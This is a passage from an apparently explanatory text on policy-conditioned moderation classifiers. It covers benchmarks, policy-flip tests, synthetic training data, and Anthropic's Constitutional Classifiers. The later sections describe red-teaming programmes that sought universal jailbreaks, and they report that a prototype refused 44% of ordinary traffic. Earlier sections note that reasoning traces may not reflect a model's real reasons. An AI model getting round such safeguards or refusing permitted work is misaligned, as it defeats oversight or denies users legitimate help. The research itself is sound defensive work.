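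The team tested accuracy on GuardSet-X, a collection of policy-based cases, and on a harder version of DynaBench with the rules shuffled and some of the violated rules removed.

| | GuardSet-X | Harder DynaBench | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion), no reasoning | 75.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 s |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), written reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.38 s |
| DynaGuard (8 billion) | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.30 s |
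| LPG (4 billion) | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.75 s |

LPG was about 11 times as fast as Qwen3 writing out its reasoning. Its 15-point lead over DynaGuard on GuardSet-X is weak evidence for the benefit of latent reasoning, because LPG was trained on other examples from that collection and DynaGuard was not. Both were trained on DynaBench, where LPG led by only 0.4 points.

A better test of the method is to vary the reasoning while keeping the training data the same. On the harder DynaBench, a version with no latent tokens scored 68.1%. The standard version, with ten, scored 72.2% in 0.87 seconds, and written reasoning reached about 73.1% in just over four seconds. Written reasoning therefore added about five points, and latent tokens added about four. The gain from reasoning is larger than DynaGuard's, possibly because removing and shuffling rules makes it harder to guess the verdict from the conversation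 alone.

A moderator can't read latent tokens. If LPG flagged the post about leftover pills, the moderator would see which rule it cited but not how it had interpreted "get rid of".

### Using a reasoner only where it is needed

Running a reasoning model on every item takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. It often starts with strict policies when it releases a model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. It uses two methods to limit the computing power and time that the reasoning takes.

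One approach is to use a small classifier to select what the reasoner examines. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs fast classifiers tuned for high recall, then runs Safety Reasoner on the posts they flag. Recall matters more than precision in the first stage because the reasoner can clear false positives but never receives the posts that the classifiers miss.

*AdaGuard* measured 570 output tokens per item at medium effort, so a million forum posts would require 570 million. If a first classifier sent only 5% of posts to the reasoner, the figure would drop to 28.5 million. But if that classifier caught 95% of violations and the reasoner recognised 90% of those, the system would find only 85.5% of violations.

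For the first classifier, OpenAI uses models like those behind its moderation service, which were trained on labelled examples, so its system as a whole still depends on labels. A small forum could instead use a policy-conditioned classifier that answers in one token, with a low threshold.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides some support for using specialised classifiers first. It compared 33 systems on harmful and harmless content. The best specialised classifiers matched the best general-purpose models, with detection rates between 93% and 96%, and the typical specialised classifier was about five times as fast. But the content-moderation data deliberately excluded borderline cases, so the result supports using small models for clear posts like the oxycodone advert, not for the leftover-pills question.

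*AdaGuard* builds the choice into a single model, which predicts whether each rule will be hard to apply to the content and writes a trace only if it expects difficulty. The team taught it when to reason with a system of rewards. Whenever the model chose to write a trace during this training, the team also had it answer without one:

- If reasoning corrected a wrong answer, the model earned 1.5 points.
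- If reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, it lost 1.25.
- If the answer was right either way, it earned 1 point on a hard case and 0.8 on an easy one.

In the finished model, the adaptive mode had an average F1 of 90.3% and took 7.5 seconds per item. Always reasoning gave 89.7% in 11.6 seconds, and never reasoning gave 89.3% in 2.6 seconds. The adaptive mode took about a third less time than always reasoning, but never reasoning was much faster still, with an F1 only one point below the adaptive mode's.

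OpenAI's other method is asynchronous checking, in which the user doesn't wait for the verdict. The forum could publish a post at once and remove it if the reasoner later finds a violation. For most posts, a delay of 20 seconds would do little harm, though someone might see a drug advert and contact the seller in that time. The method is less suitable for screening a chatbot's answers for dangerous instructions, because the user may have read them before the check finishes. For image generation and its video model Sora 2, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check outputs step by step and block unsafe ones in real time.

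### Whether the explanation matches the cause

A reasoning trace may not accurately record how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it is meant to apply. OpenAI didn't directly train the models' chains of thought to take any particular form. This avoids teaching a model to write reasoning that merely looks good, but it also means that training didn't directly penalise misquoted rules.

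Other projects trained on traces that call for caution because of how they were produced. For *LPG*, a large Qwen model wrote the teacher's explanations after receiving the correct verdict. These explanations justify a known answer, and a model trained on them may learn to produce convincing justifications. DynaGuard can give a quick verdict and then explain it, but that explanation can't have helped produce the verdict. The same is true of the rationale at the end of the fuller record in OpenAI's guide, although that model has already reasoned in its other channel.

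None of these projects reports a test showing that the written explanations match the causes of the verdicts. *AdaGuard*'s comparison of answers with and without a trace can show that reasoning changed a verdict, but not that the stated reason caused the change. A more direct test would alter one step of the trace, for instance by stating that the post about leftover pills names a price, and check whether the verdict changes as the policy requires.

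Moderators can still use an explanation to find errors. If the trace wrongly describes a post as inviting contact, a volunteer can see the mistake immediately, whatever caused the verdict. But a sound explanation doesn't show that the model will treat the next similar post the same way. OpenAI also advises keeping the raw reasoning among developers and safety staff, so a forum that wants to tell members why it removed their posts should use the short rationale and have someone check it against the rule.

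## Testing whether a classifier follows the policy it is given

High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier used its policy, because policies and common ideas of harm largely agree. Suppose the forum's drug rule agrees with common ideas of harm on 950 of 1,000 test posts. The other 50 are members' accounts of their own drug use, which sound harmful but which the rule allows. A classifier that ignores the rule and flags whatever sounds harmful scores 95%. One that applies the rule but gets 6% of the posts wrong scores 94%, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order.

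The wording of a benchmark's cases can also reveal which ones violate the policy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested simple models that count the words in each case and never receive the policy. They measured the chance that such a model scores a random violation above a random compliant case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best one reached 0.982 on DynaBench and at least 0.90 on a newer benchmark called SafePyramid. Word-counting models have to be trained on labelled examples of the same kind, which gives them an advantage over a classifier that has never seen the benchmark. Still, a classifier that scores high on these tests may have used similar clues.

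### Changing the rule and keeping the post

A policy flip tests a classifier by changing the policy so that the correct verdict on the same content changes. For example, the forum could delete its ban on offers to "buy, sell or trade controlled drugs" and ask the classifier for a new verdict on "Selling my leftover oxycodone, message me."

After the deletion, the rule only lists things members may post, and a reader could conclude that everything else is prohibited. The forum should therefore add a sentence to both versions saying that anything the policy doesn't prohibit is allowed. The forum also needs posts whose verdicts should be the same under both versions. In this table, the forum has a separate rule against threats.

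| Post | Full policy | Ban on drug sales deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Selling leftover oxycodone | violates | allowed |
| Drinking while taking prescribed diazepam | allowed | allowed |
| A threat to hurt another member | violates | violates |

A classifier that ignores the policy can get five of these six verdicts right, missing only the sale post under the edited policy. A classifier that allows everything whenever a policy looks unusual would get that post right but would wrongly allow the threat.

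*Jev-Guard* (2026), which covers a model that checks AI agents' actions, shows why these controls matter. Its developers edited rules and tested the model on 30 actions whose correct verdict changed and 30 controls whose correct verdict didn't. The model produces two separate outputs. Its choice between "compliant" and "violating" was right under both versions of the rules for 21 of the 30 changed cases and all 30 controls. Its safe-or-unsafe verdict was right for all 30 changed cases but only 24 controls, because it kept calling six permitted actions unsafe, an error the changed cases alone would not have revealed.

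### Removing only the violated rule

*LPG* reports a flip test on three models. The researchers gave each model the same conversations with the full list of rules, with no rules, and with only the violated rules removed. Removing the violated rules changes the correct verdict on every violating conversation to "safe". The lists in DynaBench average 13.8 rules, with a maximum of 91. The figures below are percentages.

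| | F1, full policy | F1, no policy | Verdicts that correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 26.9 | below 6 | 64 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), with reasoning | 55.1 | below 6 | 82 |
| DynaGuard (8 billion) | 56.6 | below 6 | 36 |

With no rules, the models labelled nearly every conversation safe, so DynaGuard needs some policy before it flags a conversation. But when it had a list of rules that lacked the relevant one, it usually flagged the conversation anyway. It may have relied on clues in the conversation, which its training data allowed.

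The 64% for plain Qwen3 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether a conversation the model had already called safe counts as a change. Judging by its accuracy and F1 with the full policy, Qwen3 correctly flagged only about 7% of all conversations, so the 64% either is based on few verdicts or includes many that never changed. The contrast between the reasoning model and DynaGuard is more reliable because they correctly flagged similar shares of the conversations, about 21% and 18%.

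The researchers conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training weakened an ability that general-purpose models keep. Their test doesn't establish this, because it didn't include the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DynaGuard was trained from.

### Changing the order of the rules

Shuffling a list of independent rules shouldn't change a classifier's verdicts. *LPG* tests this on the policy-based cases in GuardSet-X. It measures consistency, which is the average agreement among a model's verdicts on the same item across different rule orders.

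| | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner (3 billion) | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard (8 billion) | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard's accuracy fell the most, by 7.4 points, although its verdicts were more consistent than those of two other models. GuardReasoner's accuracy rose, but its verdicts changed most often, so average accuracy can hold steady or rise while many individual verdicts change. On the forum, moving the drug rule from the top of the page to the bottom could therefore change which posts stay up.

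The team also combined both changes in a harder version of DynaBench, shuffling half of the rule lists and removing the violated rules from 30% of the violating examples. The four-billion-parameter DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original benchmark to 59.5% on the harder version. LPG, whose training examples each came with a freshly sampled and shuffled list of rules, fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. Plain Qwen3 rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, probably because it usually answers "safe", and removing rules makes that answer correct more often.

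LPG has since done badly on a different flip, in which Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule that a case violated with a permissive counterpart. They report that LPG's verdicts barely changed, even though it cited the position of the relevant rule correctly 91–95% of the time. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the rule determined the verdict, because a model can decide that a case looks like a violation and then find the rule on the same subject.

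They also built a test that crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. The forum's rule, its reversed version B, and the oxycodone and diazepam posts form such a set. A classifier that looks only at the post or only at the rule gets half the answers right. None of the fast classifiers they tested passed, but a model that reasoned step by step did. Some of those classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, never received the rule, so their failure isn't evidence of how well a model reads one.

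### SafePyramid's three levels

Real policies often change by gaining exceptions and new terms rather than losing whole rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how models cope with each. Their benchmark has 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies:

- At the first level, the model can judge every rule separately. Some rules are distractors, which concern the same topic as the conversation but don't apply to anything in it.
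- The second level adds rules that depend on one another. An exception can waive a ban, as if the forum let pharmacies offer to take back unused tablets. A condition can make a rule stricter, as if members could describe their drug use but had to leave out doses when replying to a teenager.
- The third level keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in a fictional framework with new terms. The forum's rule might prohibit "passing ember goods across the inner ring" and define each term, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about drugs.

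The model has to return the exact set of violated rules, which contains an average of between 5.5 and 6.8 rules per conversation. The researchers tested ten general-purpose models on whole policies. Of the five guard models, only the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard could return such a set, so the other three judged one rule at a time and a program combined their answers. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the set was exactly right.

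| | Single rules | Dependent rules | New frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general-purpose models, whole policy | 39.2–58.1 | 19.3–35.3 | 3.5–13.7 |
| GPT‑5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT‑5.5, rule by rule | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
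| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rule by rule | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard (8 billion), rule by rule | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard (8 billion), rule by rule | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM (14 billion), rule by rule | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Exact matching, like OpenAI's multi-policy test, gets harder as policies grow. The average policy has 16 rules at the first level, 29 at the second and 33 at the third. If errors were independent, GPT‑5.5's score of 54.0% at the first level would mean about 96% accuracy on each rule. The same accuracy per rule would give about 33% at the second level, close to the 35.3% it scored, so its drop between the first two levels may come mostly from having more rules to judge. At the third level it would give 28%, far above the actual 12.9%, so the new frameworks clearly made each judgement harder. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same calculation gives 18% at the second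 level, but it scored 2.0%, so the number of rules alone can't explain its drop.

Judging rule by rule raised that 2.0% to 42.3%. In this mode, the researchers also organised the related parts of the policy for the model, so it no longer had to find which exceptions affected which ban. An operator would have to do the same for its own policy and make about 29 calls per conversation instead of one.

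The errors at each level had different causes. With single rules, models often matched a keyword and missed who was speaking. GPT‑5.5, for instance, could treat a claim the chatbot had only quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. With dependent rules, models tended to apply an exception when one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. On the forum, a model making this error might allow a dealer's advert because it mentions a pharmacy.

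More reasoning helped on the harder levels. Raising GPT‑5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting improved a more lenient matching score by 5.5 points with dependent rules and 14.5 points with new frameworks, but made little difference with single rules. Extra reasoning may therefore be worthwhile for policies with many exceptions, even though it did not help gpt-oss-safeguard on general harms.

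Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models chose the labels by majority vote. Domain experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how trained moderators would perform, so it is unclear how far below human performance these scores are.

### The same image under two policies

Song and colleagues, who developed PolicyShiftGuard, based their scoring on policy flips, where one policy allows an image and another prohibits it. Their benchmark combines 265 images and 28 policies into 2,000 test items. All but three of the images appear under both policies that allow them and policies that prohibit them. For example, a medical-reference policy permits an anatomical drawing that a strict family policy blocks.

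They calculate a Policy Shift Score in three steps:

1. For each image and category of risk, they list every pair of items with opposite correct verdicts.
2. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right.
3. They take the share of correct pairs for each image and category, then average these shares.

Suppose an image is tested under two policies that prohibit it and one that allows it. Pairing each strict policy with the permissive one gives two pairs. A model that judges the image correctly under the permissive policy and only one of the strict ones scores 50%. A model that flags the image every time scores zero, although two of its three verdicts are right, because it gets the permissive policy wrong in both pairs.

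The figures below are percentages, averaged over familiar and new policies. Half the items are violations, so a classifier that flags everything would get 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7%.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3 billion) | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
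| GPT‑5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion) | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL had a slightly higher F1 than GPT‑5.4, but it got only about 3% of the flips right, compared with almost 46% for GPT‑5.4. Its F1 comes mainly from flagging most images. Larger models did better, but even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen missed nearly three quarters of the flips. Some failures may come from misreading the image rather than ignoring the policy. Most models did worse on privacy and regulated goods than on nudity and violence, which are easier to see.

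PolicyShiftGuard started from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table, so its training raised the paired score from 4.8 to 72.1. Most of that gain came before the training stage that added a loss for matched pairs. That stage raised the paired score on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8.

An average score across policies can also hide complete failure under some of them. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), which tests images under five policies, Llama Guard scored 100 under one policy, 42.4 under another and 0 under the other three.

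### Llama Guard on Bluesky posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested two safety classifiers and the general-purpose models they were based on, using its Bluesky posts. These are the results for the random posts, fewer than 3% of which were unsafe.

| | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own taxonomy | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
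| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral base model, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The paper highlights scores of 0.14 for Llama Guard and 0.44 for its base model, but only the base model was given Bluesky's policy. With the same policy, Llama Guard scored 0.24, closing about a third of the gap. Llama Guard did respond to the policy, with its false-positive rate on the benchmark's safe posts falling from 15.3% to 4.5%. The base model's rate was 2.0%.

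The researchers attribute the remaining gap to training on a fixed taxonomy, but model size may also contribute. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model. The recall figures are also imprecise, since the difference between 0.42 and 0.50 is about two posts.

Shieldstral's result is more surprising, because its developers trained it to handle new categories. It found nearly every violation but flagged a third of all posts. Its training paired content with a short question, whereas Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long. That difference in length may explain the result, and asking one question per category might have worked better.

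### Fixed ideas of harm, interacting rules and long policies

Classifiers may fail to follow a policy because training has fixed what they classify as a violation, because the rules interact, or because the policy is too long for them to apply reliably. These experiments only partly distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence that classifiers apply a fixed idea of a violation is strongest where the policy is short or its length hardly changes. The crossed test needs only one rule for each scenario, so fast classifiers can't have failed it because of policy length or interactions between rules. In PolicyShiftGuard's benchmark, every item comes with seven active policies, and flagging most images still produced a respectable F1 with almost no correct flips. *LPG*'s removal test also supports this conclusion, although its rule lists remained long, which may have led DynaGuard to judge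 the conversation alone.

However, "harm" is too narrow a description of what these models learned. Many of DynaGuard's training rules concern matters such as discounts and refunds, so it may have learned what a broken rule tends to look like in a conversation. Specialised training can also make a classifier more responsive to its policy. PolicyShiftGuard became far more responsive than its base model after training on images whose labels changed with the policy, the same idea as CoPE's contradictory examples.

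SafePyramid provides the best evidence that interacting rules cause errors, since gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell much further than the number of rules would predict. But the second level adds 13 rules as well as the dependencies, and the rule-by-rule mode removes both difficulties, so neither comparison isolates the effect of interaction. SafePyramid also traces some errors to misapplied exceptions, which supports interaction as a cause but doesn't show how much it contributes.

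The effect of policy length has the least direct evidence. The rule-order results show that a rule's position can affect the verdict, but *LPG* didn't compare short lists with long ones. The forum could isolate length by keeping the same flip and adding rules about unrelated subjects, such as copyright or spam. Adding an exception to a short policy would test how rules interact. Running both versions on a classifier and on the model it was trained from, at the same size, would show what the training had changed. None of these studies varies length, interaction and training together.

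## Generating training examples from written rules

The forum could also use its policy to generate synthetic posts and train a classifier on them before any real post arrives. The classifier doesn't take the policy as input when it classifies a post, so it can be small and fast however long the policy is. But the forum has to generate new examples and retrain the classifier after every rule change.

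### From a rule to a training set

Anthropic developed a detailed version of this method to keep its chatbot, Claude, from helping people make weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the pipeline. Applied to the forum's rewritten drug rule, it would have six steps:

1. Write the constitution. The forum lists prohibited categories, such as selling drugs, swapping them, giving them away and asking other members for them. It also lists permitted categories, such as questions about disposal, accounts of personal use, news and fiction.
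2. Generate content for each category. A language model writes many posts per category. For a chatbot, it writes users' requests and then a harmful and a harmless answer to each.
3. Filter out failures. Another model removes refusals and text that has nothing to do with the category.
4. Vary the language and style. Models translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some to resemble known attempts to evade a safeguard. The label stays the same because the meaning should.
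5. Add ordinary harmless content, such as posts about football or cooking, so that the classifier doesn't learn to expect a drug post every time.
6. Train the classifier and choose its threshold.

The generator in step 2 must write examples that violate the policy. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, which it had trained to help with requests but had not trained to refuse harmful ones. If a small forum uses a commercial model, the model may refuse to write drug adverts.

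### Two opposed posts and their labels

Here are two posts that a generator might write for the forum:

| Post | What the generator was told to write | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I've got half a box of diazepam left over. Message me if you want it." | An offer to give drugs away | violates |
| "I've got half a box of diazepam left over. Will the pharmacy take it back?" | A question about disposal | allowed |

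The program copied each post's label from the instruction that produced it, and nobody judged either post. Both posts have the same first sentence, so the classifier can't tell them apart by the name of the drug or the words "left over", and has to learn from what the writer wants to do with the tablets. CoPE's developers applied the same idea in reverse, keeping the post and changing the policy.

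Copying the label is safe only if the generator followed its prompt. Suppose the prompt asked for an offer and the generator produced "I've got half a box of diazepam left over that I don't need." Under the forum's tie-break, this counts as a disposal question and is allowed, but its stored label is still "violates".

The developer could have a second model judge each post under the policy and discard those where its verdict differs from the instruction. This would catch the diazepam post if the second model applied the tie-break correctly. Like CoPE's binocular labelling, it would miss any mistake made both times. The check may also discard good but difficult examples, which the classifier needs to learn where the boundary lies.

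### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built two classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a chatbot to give detailed answers to nearly any prohibited question in a subject. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input classifier checks what the user writes, and the output classifier checks the chatbot's answer while the chatbot is writing it.

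The constitution they published for chemical weapons has a short list of prohibited categories and a much longer list of permitted ones. The permitted categories fall into three groups:

- harmless chemistry, such as cleaning products, cooking and school experiments
- harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID
- harmless requests on other subjects, such as a workout plan or a film review

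The constitution permits requests for a fake ID because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Claude's ordinary training is supposed to deal with other harms. A classifier that flagged the fake ID request would be applying a general idea of harm instead of this constitution.

Sharma and colleagues combined training data generated by language models with harmless content that outside contractors collected. They didn't use customers' conversations with Claude for this purpose. The method avoids labelling violations by hand, but it still depends on people for examples of ordinary use.

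### How the output classifier stops an answer midway

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a classifier that waited for the end would be too late. Anthropic's output classifier produces a score after every token. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

The training data have only one label for each complete answer, and the classifier has to learn to predict it from the beginning of the answer. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *p*ₖ be the classifier's predicted probability of harm after the first *k* of *T* tokens. The training loss is:

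loss = λ · *L*(next token) + BCE(*y*, *p*₁) + BCE(*y*, *p*₂) + … + BCE(*y*, *p*_T)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes:

BCE(*y*, *p*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

The other term, *L*(next token), is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It helps the model keep its general knowledge of language while it learns to classify, and the constant λ sets the term's weight.

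Suppose the forum added a chatbot, and one of its answers began "Many people have tablets left over after treatment." The answer could go on to recommend a pharmacy or explain how to find a buyer. If half the training answers with this opening are harmful, the classifier minimizes its loss on the opening by assigning it a 0.5 probability of harm. That probability should fall if the next words are about a pharmacy and rise if they are about buyers. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would let the opening through and stop the answer soon after it turned to selling.

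Scoring each token separately doesn't quite match how the system works, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. A single high score ruins a harmless answer, even if every later score is low. The team therefore also used the highest score so far as the prediction at each token. One early spike in a harmless answer then adds to the loss at every later token, which reflects its real effect. But with this method only the highest-scoring token gets a training signal, which can make training unstable, so the team started with the separate scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

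To check whether the system stopped answers early enough, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each flagged one at the token where its score crossed the threshold. A language model judged that 117 of the shortened answers were already harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. During human testing, a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success depended on it.

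### What 405 invited attackers found

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, which means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to a programme run with the security company HackerOne, and about 183 took an active part. They received ten questions that the system should refuse to answer and tried to find one strategy that would make it answer all ten. A successful report could earn up to $15,000.

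An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. A language model scored the answers against a list of expected points for each question. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, find out which answers had counted, and try once more. Anthropic estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Its claim of "over 3,000" hours is based on this estimate.

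None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. A stricter standard required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave. Under that standard, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This made it of little use as a product, and its strictness must have made it harder to attack. The test shows that generated data can produce a classifier that withstands months of determined attacks if the operator accepts any number of false positives, but it doesn't show that a usable version would do as well.

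### A version for everyday use

To make a more practical version, the team wrote a longer list of permitted categories, generated more varied data and reset the thresholds. It also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

The team tested the classifiers on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The chatbot refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Using typical message lengths and Anthropic's prices, the team estimated that the classifiers increased the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%.

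These results are much closer to what an operator needs, but the attacks were easier to block in one respect, because a program had assembled them in advance, whereas the human red-teamers could study each refusal and adapt. The team also set the thresholds to catch as many of its collected attempts as possible while limiting false positives, so the 95% may be slightly optimistic.

Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with policy-as-prompt, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions alone, instructions with step-by-step reasoning, or instructions with 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less than all three. In a separate experiment, adding more examples to the prompt generally helped, but the prompted model still didn't match the smaller trained one.

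The comparison is not entirely fair to prompting. The prompt described the prohibited content in general terms and instructed the model to avoid being "too overzealous", but it left out the constitution's lists of prohibited and permitted categories. The trained classifiers had learned from thousands of examples based on those lists. A prompt with the full constitution would have been a better test of whether generating data is worth the effort.

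### What the permitted categories and extra data contribute

To find out which parts of the pipeline mattered, Sharma and colleagues changed one part at a time and retrained. They measured how many attacks each classifier caught when its false positives stayed within a fixed limit.

When the team removed all the data generated from permitted categories but kept the contractors' harmless content, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. The paper reports a benefit of over 40% from including this data. Without these harmless examples, the classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about chemistry, so the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them, and more attacks score below it. Removing any one of the three groups of permitted categories also reduced performance, especially for the output classifier.

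Larger training sets and more kinds of rewriting in step 4 both substantially improved detection, though the gains from rewriting were less consistent. Larger classifiers also did better.

Classifiers also did better when they were built from a model that had only learned to predict text, rather than from the finished chatbot. The team suspects that a chatbot's safety training gives it a broad idea of harm that conflicts with the constitution. For example, it might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas the constitution concerns only chemical weapons. This fits the evidence from policy flips that earlier training can determine what a classifier counts as a violation.

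### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Anthropic still generated the training data from a constitution in much the same way. The main changes were in what the classifiers read and when they ran:

- An exchange classifier replaces the separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. It reads the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own.
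- A two-stage design, similar to OpenAI's, sends only what a cheap classifier flags to a larger one.
- In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe. It calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that the chatbot's own network has already computed while writing the answer, so it costs almost nothing to run.

The team ran a new red-teaming programme with eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

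| | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The red-teamers tested the older design with thresholds that flagged only 0.1% of a public set of real chatbot conversations. They found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. This usable version of the older design was therefore much easier to defeat than the 2025 prototype.

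Over an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. But vulnerabilities were so rare that the systems are hard to rank. If the final system were only as secure as the oldest one, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

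The clearest improvement is in compute, which fell about fortyfold from the exchange classifier to the final system. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

The probe also uses a different loss, which deals with the ambiguous opening in another way. In the leftover-tablets answer, the original loss pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, although the opening itself is harmless. The new loss gives each position *k* a weight that depends on the probe's score *z*ₖ, averaged over the last 16 tokens:

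*w*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all positions *j*)

Here *z* is a logit, so negative values mean "probably harmless". If a harmful answer had only two positions, with scores of −4 for the opening and 3 for the part about finding a buyer, the opening would get 0.1% of the weight, so scoring it as harmless would add almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless answer, a high positive score gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

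### ShieldGemma's human labels

Google's developers also generated content from written categories, but they didn't trust the generator's labels. For *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they had a language model write 50,000 user requests and 50,000 pairs of requests and answers. The instructions specified the type of harm, topic, format and country. One instruction was to write hate speech stereotyping chefs, in the form of a report. The model produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are, which is unkind but falls short of hate speech.

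The team added 20,000 examples that a model had written to be more varied or more difficult, and 14,000 from conversations that Anthropic had published for research on helpfulness and harmlessness. Labelling all 134,000 would have been expensive, so the team selected 15,000 in three steps:

1. A program grouped similar examples together.
2. An early Gemma model estimated the probability that each example broke the policy. The program favoured examples with a probability near 0.5, where a human label would teach the classifier most, and also kept some confident ones in case the model was wrong.
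3. The program drew from each group in turn, so that near-duplicates didn't dominate.

Three people then judged each selected example, and the majority decided the label. Of the 4,500 examples set aside for testing, they judged 2,671 (59%) harmless. This suggests it would have been risky to treat every example written for a harm category as a violation. The 59% is not the generator's error rate, however, because the pipeline was also designed to produce some harmless content.

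After labelling, the team used a model to make copies of some training examples with one identity swapped for another, such as a different nationality or religion. The copies kept the original labels, and people removed bad copies. This was meant to stop the classifier from treating the mention of a particular group as a sign of hate.

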